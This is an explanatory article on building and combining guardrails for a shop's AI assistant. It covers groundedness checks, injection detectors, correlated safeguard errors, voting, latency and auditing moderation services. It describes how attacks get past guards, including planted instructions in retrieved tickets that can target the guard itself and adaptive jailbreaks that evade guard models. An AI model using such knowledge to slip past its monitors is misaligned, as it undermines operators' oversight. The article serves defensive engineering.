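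RAGTruth is the closest of the three datasets to the shop's situation because it contains real mistakes by assistants answering from retrieved text. Granite Guardian trails by about 4 points on RAGTruth. On ExpertQA, all three systems score about 60%, not far above guessing, and the choice between a unified and a dedicated checker makes no difference.

None of these scores is high enough for a groundedness check to block answers without review. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsupported, and a checker is right 76% of the time on both supported and unsupported answers. It catches 38 of the 50 unsupported answers but also flags 228 of the 950 supported ones. At 79.5%, it catches about 40 and wrongly flags about 195.

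*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with human labels and very long documents. In its experiments, specialized detectors left ample room for improvement, and simply asking a general language model to judge the answer was competitive with them. Errors in the labels also reduced the detectors' performance, so an operator who trains a checker on its own documents needs accurate labels.

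The case for dedicated checkers is stronger on cost and on the detail of their verdicts. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers estimated that running the whole benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4, then a leading model, and as little as $1 with small models run locally. Checking a reply sentence by sentence with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as generating it. Bespoke Labs reports a latency of about 200 milliseconds for MiniCheck on one GPU.

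According to *Granite Guardian*, MiniCheck splits a reply into separate facts, scores each against the documents and combines the scores. If the shop could see each score, it could delete the sentence about the two-day refund and keep the correct one about the 45-day limit. Granite Guardian's basic output is one verdict for the whole reply, so the shop would have to split the reply itself or rely on the guard's written reasoning.

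### How retrieved text affects the guard

A document in the guard's input can also disrupt checks unrelated to groundedness. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails based on language models by adding retrieved documents to the text being checked. Even a single harmless, irrelevant document made their verdicts significantly worse. Such a document should not change whether a request is safe, so if adding it flips the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

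The experiments used documents from one collection, and most retrieved them by keyword. Additional tests with a method that searches by meaning showed the same weakness. The researchers did not identify what causes the flips, and they acknowledge that other guardrails may be more robust.

The result supports giving each check only the text it needs, which an operator can do even with a unified model. For example, Granite Guardian's original template includes only the user's message when checking a prompt for harm. Version 4.1 makes mistakes easier because its instructions tell the model to use "all available information, including conversations, documents, and tools". An operator who sends all of this for every check may get less reliable verdicts on harm. With PGuard, an operator can't withhold retrieved documents from the check on an answer based on them, because the hidden states it classifies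 already reflect those documents.

A check for planted instructions has to receive the retrieved documents. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector in its Azure cloud, takes them separately from the user's prompt and returns a verdict on each document. The shop could therefore drop the ticket that contains planted instructions and keep the returns policy. Meta's comparison on AgentDojo showed that these detectors vary widely in quality.

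An operator could instead write a rule for Granite Guardian 4.1, such as "The document contains instructions addressed to an AI assistant". But the 4.1 template ends with a question about the assistant's last message, not a document, and the tables on the model card include no test of such a rule. IBM advises operators to test any rule they write.

A groundedness check copies the retrieved documents into the guard's own prompt, so a planted instruction can target the guard as well as the assistant. Meta kept tool outputs away from AlignmentCheck for this reason, and IBM warns that attacks may make Granite Guardian behave unexpectedly. A groundedness check can't work without the documents, so the shop should scan the ticket for planted instructions before the assistant or the groundedness check receives it.

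## False alarms, misses and delay when checks are combined

Every scan the shop adds can also stop a harmless request. Suppose it runs five checks, any of them can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the shop blocks

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or 9.6% of its harmless requests. If all five checks make their mistakes on the same requests, it blocks only 2%.

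Overlap reduces false alarms, but it makes a second detector less useful against threats. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of prompt injections. If their errors are independent, both miss the same injection 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they fail on the same cases, 20% still get through and the second detector adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. When both detectors have the same miss rate *p*, it simplifies to

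$$P_{\text{both miss}} = p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1-p)$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.4, the two detectors together miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%. The second detector then removes 9.6 points of misses instead of the 16 it would remove if the errors were independent.

The calculation for misses applies only to detectors that look for the same threat. If the shop's five checks cover five different risks, only one detector looks for each, so the shop gets the extra false alarms without a second chance to catch a threat that one detector missed. A unified guard doesn't automatically avoid the extra false alarms, because a model that scores five categories also has five ways to flag a harmless message.

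### How much errors overlap in practice

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should block. The guards were AgentTrust's 174 text-matching rules and several general language models acting as judges. In the table, a request for human review counts as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
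|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the language model behaved almost as if their errors were independent, while the two language models missed nearly five times as many actions together as independence predicts. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, using the two guards' separate miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

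$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{both miss}}}{\ln \sqrt{p_1 p_2}}$$

The two Claude models together are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, and the rules with Opus are equivalent to about 2.1. Using a second judge from another company barely helped. A DeepSeek model paired with an OpenAI model was also equivalent to about 1.3 layers when Yang counted requests for review as misses.

On that same stricter count, adding the rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 additional dangerous actions, depending on the judges. Adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. This favours mixing methods, as specialist systems do, over running several similar models. LlamaFirewall, which combines a small classifier with a large model, let 1.8% of attacks succeed, fairly close to the roughly 1.2% expected if their errors were independent.

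A detector can perform poorly even if its errors are independent of other detectors' errors. The rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions involving cloud services and other infrastructure. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A detector's own score therefore doesn't show how much it adds to a system.

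Yang's figure for the rules and Opus is based on seven cases that both missed, and nobody adapted attacks to the guards. The test cases also came from the project that built AgentTrust. On another team's collection of risky commands, every guard missed most cases, and when rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a less favourable mix of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, against an attacker who optimised prompts for each set-up. The safeguards included a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two classifiers on Vicuna's hidden states, two filters based on text statistics and a system prompt that encourages refusal. Any one of the seven could stop a request.

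| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The six additional safeguards prevented almost no attacks that the guard model missed, and they more than tripled the refusals. Without the guard model, the six together reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 57%, but none of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than the stronger safeguard in that pair alone.

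The full system refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. If the safeguards' false alarms had overlapped completely, it would have refused 39, the same number as its most restrictive safeguard. If they had been independent, it would have refused 81. The individual tests suggested 60, because many safeguards refused the same prompts. Some safeguards change the prompt or the reply, which affects the model and later checks. Operators therefore have to test the complete system, because combining individual results can badly underestimate its false alarms.

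These rates are probably much worse than an ordinary business would see, since the harmless prompts were counterparts to harmful ones and Vicuna is an old model. The guard's 3% also rose to 19% against another attack method, so a backup might help more than it did in the first test.

### Any, majority, weighted score or escalation

An operator can reduce false alarms by combining detectors' verdicts differently. Suppose three detectors check for the same threat and their errors are independent. Each misses 20% of the text that contains the threat and wrongly flags 5% of harmless text.

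| Rule for blocking | Threats missed | Harmless text blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The "any" rule produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and requiring all three detectors to flag the content does the opposite. A majority vote produces fewer of both than a single detector. But if the detectors' errors coincide completely, every rule misses 20% of harmful content and blocks 5% of harmless content.

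Majority voting also fails when specialists cover different risks. In the shop, only the personal-data detector looks for phone numbers, so the injection detector and the groundedness check would outvote it every time.

Most of the evidence on voting comes from systems other than guardrails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites one in which combining models gave less than half the gain expected if the models failed independently. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three medical models were not consistently safer than the best model available. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing voters partly by how strongly their failures correlate.

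A weighted score can give a reliable detector more influence than two weak ones. If errors are independent and detector *i* has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the evidence it contributes is

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \ln \dfrac{r_i}{f_i} & \text{if it flags the text} \\[2ex] \ln \dfrac{1-r_i}{1-f_i} & \text{if it passes the text} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a strong detector catches 80% of threats with 1% false alarms, and two weak ones each catch 60% with 20% false alarms. Each detector's result can be weighted by its log-likelihood ratio and the weights added. If only the strong detector flags a message, the total is 4.4 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 3.0. If only the two weak ones flag it, the total is 1.1 + 1.1 − 1.6 = 0.6. With a threshold of 2, the system blocks the first message and passes the second, whereas a majority vote would do the reverse. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases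 misses. The weights are harder to set when the detectors' errors correlate, because adding the results of two similar detectors may count the same evidence twice.

An operator can also escalate some cases to a stronger model, and the choice of cases determines which type of error is reduced. If the stronger model reviews only what the first guard flagged, as in PGuard's test, it removes false alarms but can't catch what the first guard missed. This applies the "all must agree" rule with less computation. Two of the detectors from the table, arranged this way, would block only 0.25% of harmless text but miss 36% of the threat. If the stronger model reviews only what the first guard passed, the result is the "any" rule, and the stronger model has to read nearly all ordinary traffic.

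Escalating low-confidence verdicts can correct both false alarms and misses, but only if the first guard has low confidence when it is wrong. GLiNER Guard's encoder often had high confidence in its wrong verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, so an operator could also escalate confident verdicts that are likely to be wrong. In its tests on unfamiliar datasets, lightweight predictors did worse than a language model given examples in its prompt, but they needed much less computation.

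When the system escalates to a person, the miss rate depends on whether someone responds. One of Yang's judges, listed in the records as GPT-5.5, escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47 and 9.8% if nobody responds.

### *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that the trade-off between protection and usefulness is unavoidable. They hypothesize that any attempt to reduce the harm that gets through will block more legitimate content, make answers less useful or add delay. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards they tested.

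The evaluation covered open guard models, commercial services and four general language models with three kinds of prompt each. Five test sets contained attacks, such as jailbreaks, injections and harmful instructions inside very long prompts. Another five contained ordinary requests and harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table averages the published F1 scores over each group of five sets and gives the delay on the harmless sets.

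| Guard | Attacks (F1) | Harmless prompts (F1) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short prompt | 76.1 | 96.6 | 0.58 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 82.0 | 96.7 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 87.8 | 91.5 | 1.84 s |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 79.5 | 96.7 | 0.97 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 86.0 | 95.9 | 1.27 s |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 84.8 | 95.8 | 4.30 s |
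| Microsoft Azure | 36.8 | 96.1 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock | 87.5 | 70.6 | 0.20 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 93.5 | 94.7 | 0.05 s |

Gemini's results with reasoning fit the hypothesis well. It scored nearly 12 points higher on attacks than with the short prompt, but 5 points lower on harmless prompts, and took three times as long. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, its F1 fell from 96.3 to 82.1. If every prompt in that set counts as harmless, Gemini wrongly blocked about 7% of them with the short prompt and 30% with reasoning.

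Making the same guard stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, while better instructions or a better model can reduce one without raising the other. The detailed prompt, which defined each type of violation and gave examples, raised Gemini's score on attacks by 6 points without lowering its score on harmless prompts or adding delay on them. GPT-4o did slightly worse with reasoning than with the detailed prompt on both groups of tests, and it took over three times as long.

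Enkrypt AI's own guard had the highest average on attacks and was among the fastest, and it scored two points below the best in the table on harmless prompts. If independent tests confirmed this, the trade-off between misses, false alarms and delay would be small in practice. The results also depend on which product feature the team tested and how they set it up. Azure's F1 was 1.0 on one set of attacks and 81.6 on another, and Bedrock's was 11.2 on a public set of everyday ChatGPT prompts. Many of those prompts ask the model to play a role, as jailbreaks often do, which may explain the false alarms.

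The paper tested each guard alone, so it can't show whether two would do better together. Yang, and Alotaibi and Ahmed, later addressed that question. *SoK*, by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), extended the comparison of single guards by measuring memory use, extra delay, false alarms and how often attacks succeeded against the guard and the protected model together.

GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, gave the best protection in tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B. When it checked prompts, the average success rate of nine attack methods fell from 23.7% to 13.5%. It also caused the longest delay and used the most memory. Llama Guard added negligible delay, but 22.7% of attacks still succeeded when it checked prompts.

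These results also indicate how much a guard's misses overlap with the model's own. GuardReasoner passed 28.0% of the attack prompts on average. If the model's refusals had been independent of the guard's verdicts, about 0.237 × 0.280, or 6.6%, of attacks would have succeeded, which is about half the measured 13.5%. Most of the gap comes from X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns. It succeeded against the unprotected model 91% of the time and got past GuardReasoner 96% of the time. If the same calculation is done separately for each attack method, the average is 12.4%, close to the measured rate. The guard and the model seem to fail together mainly because some attacks are hard for both.

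### Series, parallel and cascade

Delays add up in series, and the slowest check sets the delay in parallel. In a cascade, every request waits for a fast check and a share *q* of requests also waits for a slow one:

$$T_{\text{series}} = \sum_i t_i, \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max_i t_i, \qquad T_{\text{cascade}} = t_{\text{fast}} + q\, t_{\text{slow}}$$

Kumar and colleagues measured delays of 76 milliseconds for a small injection detector, 259 for OpenAI's moderation service and 966 for GPT-4o with a short prompt. Suppose the shop uses all three in a cascade that runs the two faster checks in parallel and sends 10% of requests on to GPT-4o.

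| Arrangement | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 76 + 259 + 966 | 1,301 ms |
| Parallel | Slowest of the three | 966 ms |
| Cascade, average | 259 + 0.1 × 966 | 356 ms |
| Cascade, escalated requests | 259 + 966 | 1,225 ms |

The cascade has the shortest average delay, but one customer in ten waits longer than in the parallel arrangement. The parallel arrangement costs more because it runs GPT-4o on every request. Its real average delay would also be somewhat above 966 milliseconds, because response times vary and each request waits for its slowest check. Running the checks in series makes sense when one check rewrites text for the next, or when an early check blocks enough traffic to reduce the work for later ones.

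Input checks can also run while the protected model prepares its answer, as in NVIDIA's IORails. Wang and colleagues therefore define a guard's extra delay as the response time of the whole system minus that of the model alone. A 966-millisecond input check that starts at the same time as the model adds no delay if the model needs 1,500 milliseconds to start its reply, but adds 366 milliseconds if the model needs only 600. The operator still pays for the model's work on any request that the check blocks.

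The delay from output checks is harder to hide, because the software may have to hold back the reply until a guard has checked it. The delay from checking tool calls is even harder to hide, because a shop can discard a draft reply but shouldn't issue a refund before the check is complete.

### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), which measures misses, false alarms and delay separately. It covers Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian 4.1, gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's moderation service and several of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, as well as two general gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. NVIDIA had an interest in the result, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

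Each guard judged the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts with harm labels |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Messages from real users, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe ones |

The main score averages the F1 scores on the three datasets with equal weight, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. Because F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts, a guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on every dataset would score about 86 on XSTest but only 65 on ToxicChat.

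For this reason, the charts of recall and specificity (the share of safe prompts that a guard allows) are more useful than the average for choosing a guard. Artificial Analysis found that some models catch more unsafe prompts but also block more harmless ones, and it names no single best guard. It recommends high specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, where blocking harmless requests frustrates users. For medical tools and child safety, it recommends high recall, even if that means more false alarms.

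The team measured delay on 450 of the prompts, sending one request at a time and waiting for the complete verdict. The results show how long a guard takes on an idle server, but not under heavy traffic. The team ran the guards itself on NVIDIA B200-class processors, except for OpenAI's moderation service, which it had to call over the internet, so that service's delay is not directly comparable with the others.

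The guards' instructions also differed. Some guards used their built-in categories, while Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy for each guard that needs one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian. The wording of these policies affects those guards' scores.

The benchmark tested each guard alone and scored only prompts, although many of these guards can also judge replies. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should cover conversations and tool calls.

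## What each design makes hard to inspect or replace

A shop can't learn from a benchmark score why its guard blocked a particular message, or whether the guard will judge the next one the same way after an update. Suppose the guard blocks a customer who writes, "My courier is a killer, he left the parcel in the rain." The staff want to know which rule blocked the message and how to stop it happening again. If it keeps happening, they want to replace the guard with a better one.

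A single guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives staff little information about why it flagged a message. A model that scores several categories gives them more. OpenAI's moderation model scores 13, so staff could see, for example, that a message scored high for violence and low for everything else. The scores are more reliable for some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarises accuracy across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so part of the gap may come from how few threats the test contained.

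The mistake is hard to fix even when the shop knows its category. The shop could train the guard on harmless messages that contain violent words, but the same weights are also used to detect real threats, self-harm and prompt attacks. That training could change the results for any of them, just as extra training changed Shieldstral's general safety score, so the shop has to retest every category after fixing one. With separate detectors, the shop would retrain only the violence detector.

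### Written reasons that don't match the verdict

When a guard writes out its reasoning, staff can read why it blocked a message, but the reasoning and the verdict can disagree. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mismatch. Under-enforcement is passing a text that the guard's reasoning describes as dangerous, and over-enforcement is blocking one that it describes as harmless. For example, the shop's guard might write that the customer is only exaggerating about her courier and still answer "unsafe".

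The researchers, several of whom work at Alibaba, measure consistency with two scores from a judge model. The grounding score rates how well the reasoning applies the written policy, and the entailment score rates how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. A weight λ combines them:

$$S_{\text{consistency}} = \lambda\, S_{\text{grounding}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{entailment}}$$

If both scores run from 0 to 10 and count equally, the courier case might get 9 for grounding, since the policy allows exaggeration, and 1 for entailment, for an average of 5. A guard that misreads the policy completely but follows that misreading could also average 5, so an operator who wants to repair the guard needs to see the two scores separately.

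Wang and colleagues train their guard in two stages. First, a larger model writes reasoning for examples whose correct verdict is known, and the team discards examples with low consistency. They then find the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that most affect the reasoning and those that most affect the verdict. Further training keeps the activity of the two groups close to the pattern in consistent examples. The table shows what each stage contributes to the 7-billion-parameter version.

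| Training | Average F1 on prompts | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 8.02 |
| Filtered reasoning only | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| Internal alignment only | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| Both | 81.58 | 9.39 |

The versions with only one of the stages were equally consistent but differed by 5 points in accuracy. In another comparison, a version trained with DPO, a standard method that teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). A guard can reason coherently from a misunderstanding to the wrong verdict, so staff shouldn't treat coherent reasoning as a sign that the verdict is right. The researchers also acknowledge that people need to check their judge's scores further.

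A guardrail's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict, even when the two are consistent. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which skips written reasoning to save time and reconstructs it only when someone asks. The reconstructions are close in meaning to the reasoning of the teacher model used to train it, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89. Because these scores compare LR-Guard's reconstructions with another model's reasoning, they are weak evidence of how LR-Guard reached its own verdict.

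LR-Guard also lists the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe, which may be more useful because staff can compare the list with the message in seconds. If the list contains only "killer", they know what to fix. LR-Guard identified these words and phrases better than its teacher in six of nine tests. Guards for images need a similar check because they can describe things that aren't in the picture. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) splits such a guard's explanation into separate claims and compares each with the image.

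### Faults between the parts

The log of a modular system shows which detector blocked a message, but staff may still blame the wrong part. For example, a shop's helpline number might appear in both its returns policy and its assistant's instructions. A customer asks how to reach the shop, and the assistant gives the correct number, but the shop's guardrails block the reply.

| Step | What happened | Did the part work as configured? |
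|---|---|---|
| Personal-data check on documents | Masked the number in the returns policy | Yes, its rule covers all phone numbers |
| Assistant | Took the number from its instructions | Yes |
| Groundedness check | Found no such number in the documents and blocked the reply | Yes, because it received the masked policy |

The log names the groundedness check, but an engineer who tests that check on the original policy will find nothing wrong with it. To find the cause, the engineer needs both the text each check received and the check's verdict. But if the shop logs the unmasked text, the log will contain the personal data masking was meant to remove. The shop then has to delete old entries and restrict who can read the log.

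A router can cause failures that don't show up in the experts' logs or tests. If RouteGuard's router sends an attack to no expert, the system passes it as safe and the experts' logs have no record of it. Tests of the experts may show that one of them would have caught it. To find these misses, the operator would have to log the router's choices and send a random sample of the skipped texts to every expert. But if the router skips 10,000 texts a day and 50 of them are unsafe, a 1% sample contains an unsafe text only about every two days, and the experts may miss that one too.

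A unified platform makes these faults easier to trace by keeping all the steps in one log, provided the log includes routing decisions and changes to the text.

### Auditing a service from outside

Customers of a hosted service can't inspect its weights or training data, but they can send it test messages. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services this way, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. None of the researchers worked for the companies. The table shows error rates on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments in which most of the abuse is explicit, and on SBIC, in which much of the hate speech is implied.

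| Service | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful text missed, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, SBIC | Hateful text missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

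All five missed far more of the implied hate speech. Some of the errors come from the thresholds the researchers chose, and the companies may have changed their models since 2024.

The audit also looked for the causes of mistakes. In one test, the researchers changed only the group named in a neutral sentence and checked whether the score moved. In another, they estimated Shapley values, which divide a score among the words of a text. If *N* is the set of words and *f* is the service's score for any subset of them, word *i* receives

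$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\, \bigl( f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \bigr)$$

A word's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the score, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a service scores an empty text 0.05, "courier" 0.10, "idiot" 0.60 and "courier idiot" 0.80. Adding "idiot" raises the score by 0.55 if it is added first and by 0.70 if "courier" is already there, so its value is 0.625. The value for "courier" is 0.125, the average of 0.05 and 0.20. The two values add up to 0.75, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.80.

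The number of subsets of words doubles with each extra word, so auditors have to work from a sample. Even with a sample, this test took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft's service. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. In a set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

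The shop could use the same method on any guard, including one it runs itself. Shapley values would show that "killer" caused most of the courier message's score, though not which rule the guard applied to the word. But an audit describes a service only as it was on the day of the test, and only two of the five companies disclosed a date for their model.

### Model changes behind a hosted service

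Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, is the best-documented case of unannounced change. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an old version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found no announcement that would explain such large differences.

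The change to Perspective also affects tests of other guards. Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guards took most of its labels from toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts, so a guard's apparent misses may depend partly on which version of Perspective produced those scores.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, which announced its current moderation model, said that scores now represent probabilities, so thresholds should work much the same with future models. OpenAI's documentation is more cautious, warning that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies based on category scores may need recalibration.

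Two models can both give accurate probabilities and still flag different numbers of messages at the same threshold. Suppose 10 messages in 100 are abusive. One model gives all 100 a score of 0.1. Another gives a score of 0.9 to ten messages, nine of which are abusive, and about 0.01 to the other 90, one of which is abusive. Both sets of scores match the true rates, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first model flags nothing and the second flags ten messages.

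One OpenAI customer reported a large effect. In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork wrote that flags rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000 in a test of the switch from the previous model. This single report is unverified, and it concerns the change to the new scoring system, not an upgrade within it.

Amazon lets customers delay some changes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that handles misspellings better and supports up to 60 languages. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says that customers can choose a tier to control when they adopt new capabilities or to keep the behaviour they know. AWS also updates the models behind its safeguards automatically, so a guardrail may still change when the customer stays on the same tier. *Updates to content filtering*,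 an answer on Microsoft's public forum, says that there is no public list of changes to the Azure OpenAI content filter and that its classifiers can change without a new version of the interface. The answer isn't an official statement of policy.

An operator can check for changes in a service by running a fixed set of test messages through it every day and comparing the scores. This works for both a single model and separate detectors, but the operator has more services to monitor if the detectors come from different suppliers.

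### When new risks arrive one at a time

Operators also change guards on purpose, most often to cover a new risk. To test how well RouteGuard handles this, Mo and colleagues introduced their five domains one at a time: agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. They tuned single Qwen3Guard models of three sizes on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they trained a new 0.6-billion-parameter expert for each domain and froze the earlier ones.

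The single models became worse at naming the right category as domains arrived, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. The gradient formula for task interference explains why. When a developer trains on task B alone, the term that always lowers the error on task A disappears, and the error on A changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the tasks require opposing weight updates, training on the new data raises the error on task A, and nothing in that data corrects it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It doesn't happen in a frozen expert because the expert's weights don't change.

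The developer still has to retrain the router whenever a domain is added. Mo and colleagues retrained it each time on a 20% sample from all the domains available so far. If that means 20% of the training data, the final sample contains about 4,100 examples. The developer therefore has to keep data from every old domain. Many old examples also need new labels. For example, a case in which an agent gives away access to a smart lock also belongs to cybersecurity once that domain exists. After each update, the developer should retest the old domains, because the new router may stop sending some cases to an expert that judges them correctly.

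The comparison also favours RouteGuard because its router saw examples from the old domains at every stage, while the single models apparently trained only on the new one. A developer could give a single model the same 20% sample, a common remedy for forgetting known as rehearsal. The paper doesn't test this, so the experiment is good evidence against tuning a single guard on new risks alone, but weak evidence that a single guard has to lose accuracy. Mo and colleagues describe the experiment as a practical setting, not as a test of learning without old data.

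### Swapping one injection detector

Replacing the shop's injection detector with a better one should be the easiest change to make in a modular design, since the rest of the system stays the same.

Detectors are hard to replace partly because they return different kinds of answers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compared several commercial services and converted their results to a common scale. Microsoft's service returned a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor a whole number from 0 to 3, Lakera Guard one of five levels of likelihood, and OpenAI's service any value between 0 and 1. The benchmark converts Lakera's "likely" to 0.50 and "very likely" to 0.75. An operator who switched to Lakera and kept an old threshold of 0.60 could raise it to 0.70 without changing any verdicts, because no converted score falls between those values. A score of 0.75 also doesn't mean that 75% of such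 messages are attacks, since it only marks a position on the scale.

Detectors also differ in how much text they process. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from its published documentation. An injection detector with such a limit would miss a line planted at the end of a long support ticket, so the shop has to split documents and test whether the detector processes every piece.

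A common interface solves part of the problem. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library wraps many guards so that developers can call them in a similar way. Granite Guardian answers "yes" when a text meets the stated criterion. *GraniteGuardian*, the library's documentation for this guard, explains that the wrapper turns "yes" into `valid = False` because the criterion is meant to describe a violation. The shop would therefore have to write the criterion as "The reply leaves out the 45-day limit" rather than "The reply mentions the 45-day limit".

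Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. If the shop mixes up the two meanings of the detector's output, it lets those 90 attacks through and blocks 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Staff would notice the mistake quickly if the detector were blocking traffic, but they might not if it were only logging results.

Scores from different guardrails aren't interchangeable, even when the guardrails share an interface. The Granite Guardian wrapper's declared result is a true-or-false value and two pieces of text, without a number, while *OpenAI Moderation* describes a wrapper that returns a score for each of 13 categories. A threshold set for those scores can't be applied to Granite Guardian's result. The Granite Guardian wrapper also accepts only version 4.1, so the shop can't move to a newer version until Mozilla.ai adds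 it.

Next, the shop has to choose a threshold for the new detector, ideally by testing it on the shop's own harmless messages. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000, the measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 10,000 messages a day, that means about 50 to 180 false alarms.

The shop should then replay attacks that the old detector has already faced. The results of a test with 100 known injections might look like this:

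| | New detector catches it | New detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector caught it | 72 | 8 |
| Old detector missed it | 14 | 6 |

The new detector catches 86 attacks, compared with 80 for the old one. It catches 14 that the old one missed but misses eight that the old one caught, and staff should look at those eight before deciding whether to switch. The improvement may also be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time if the detectors were equally good.

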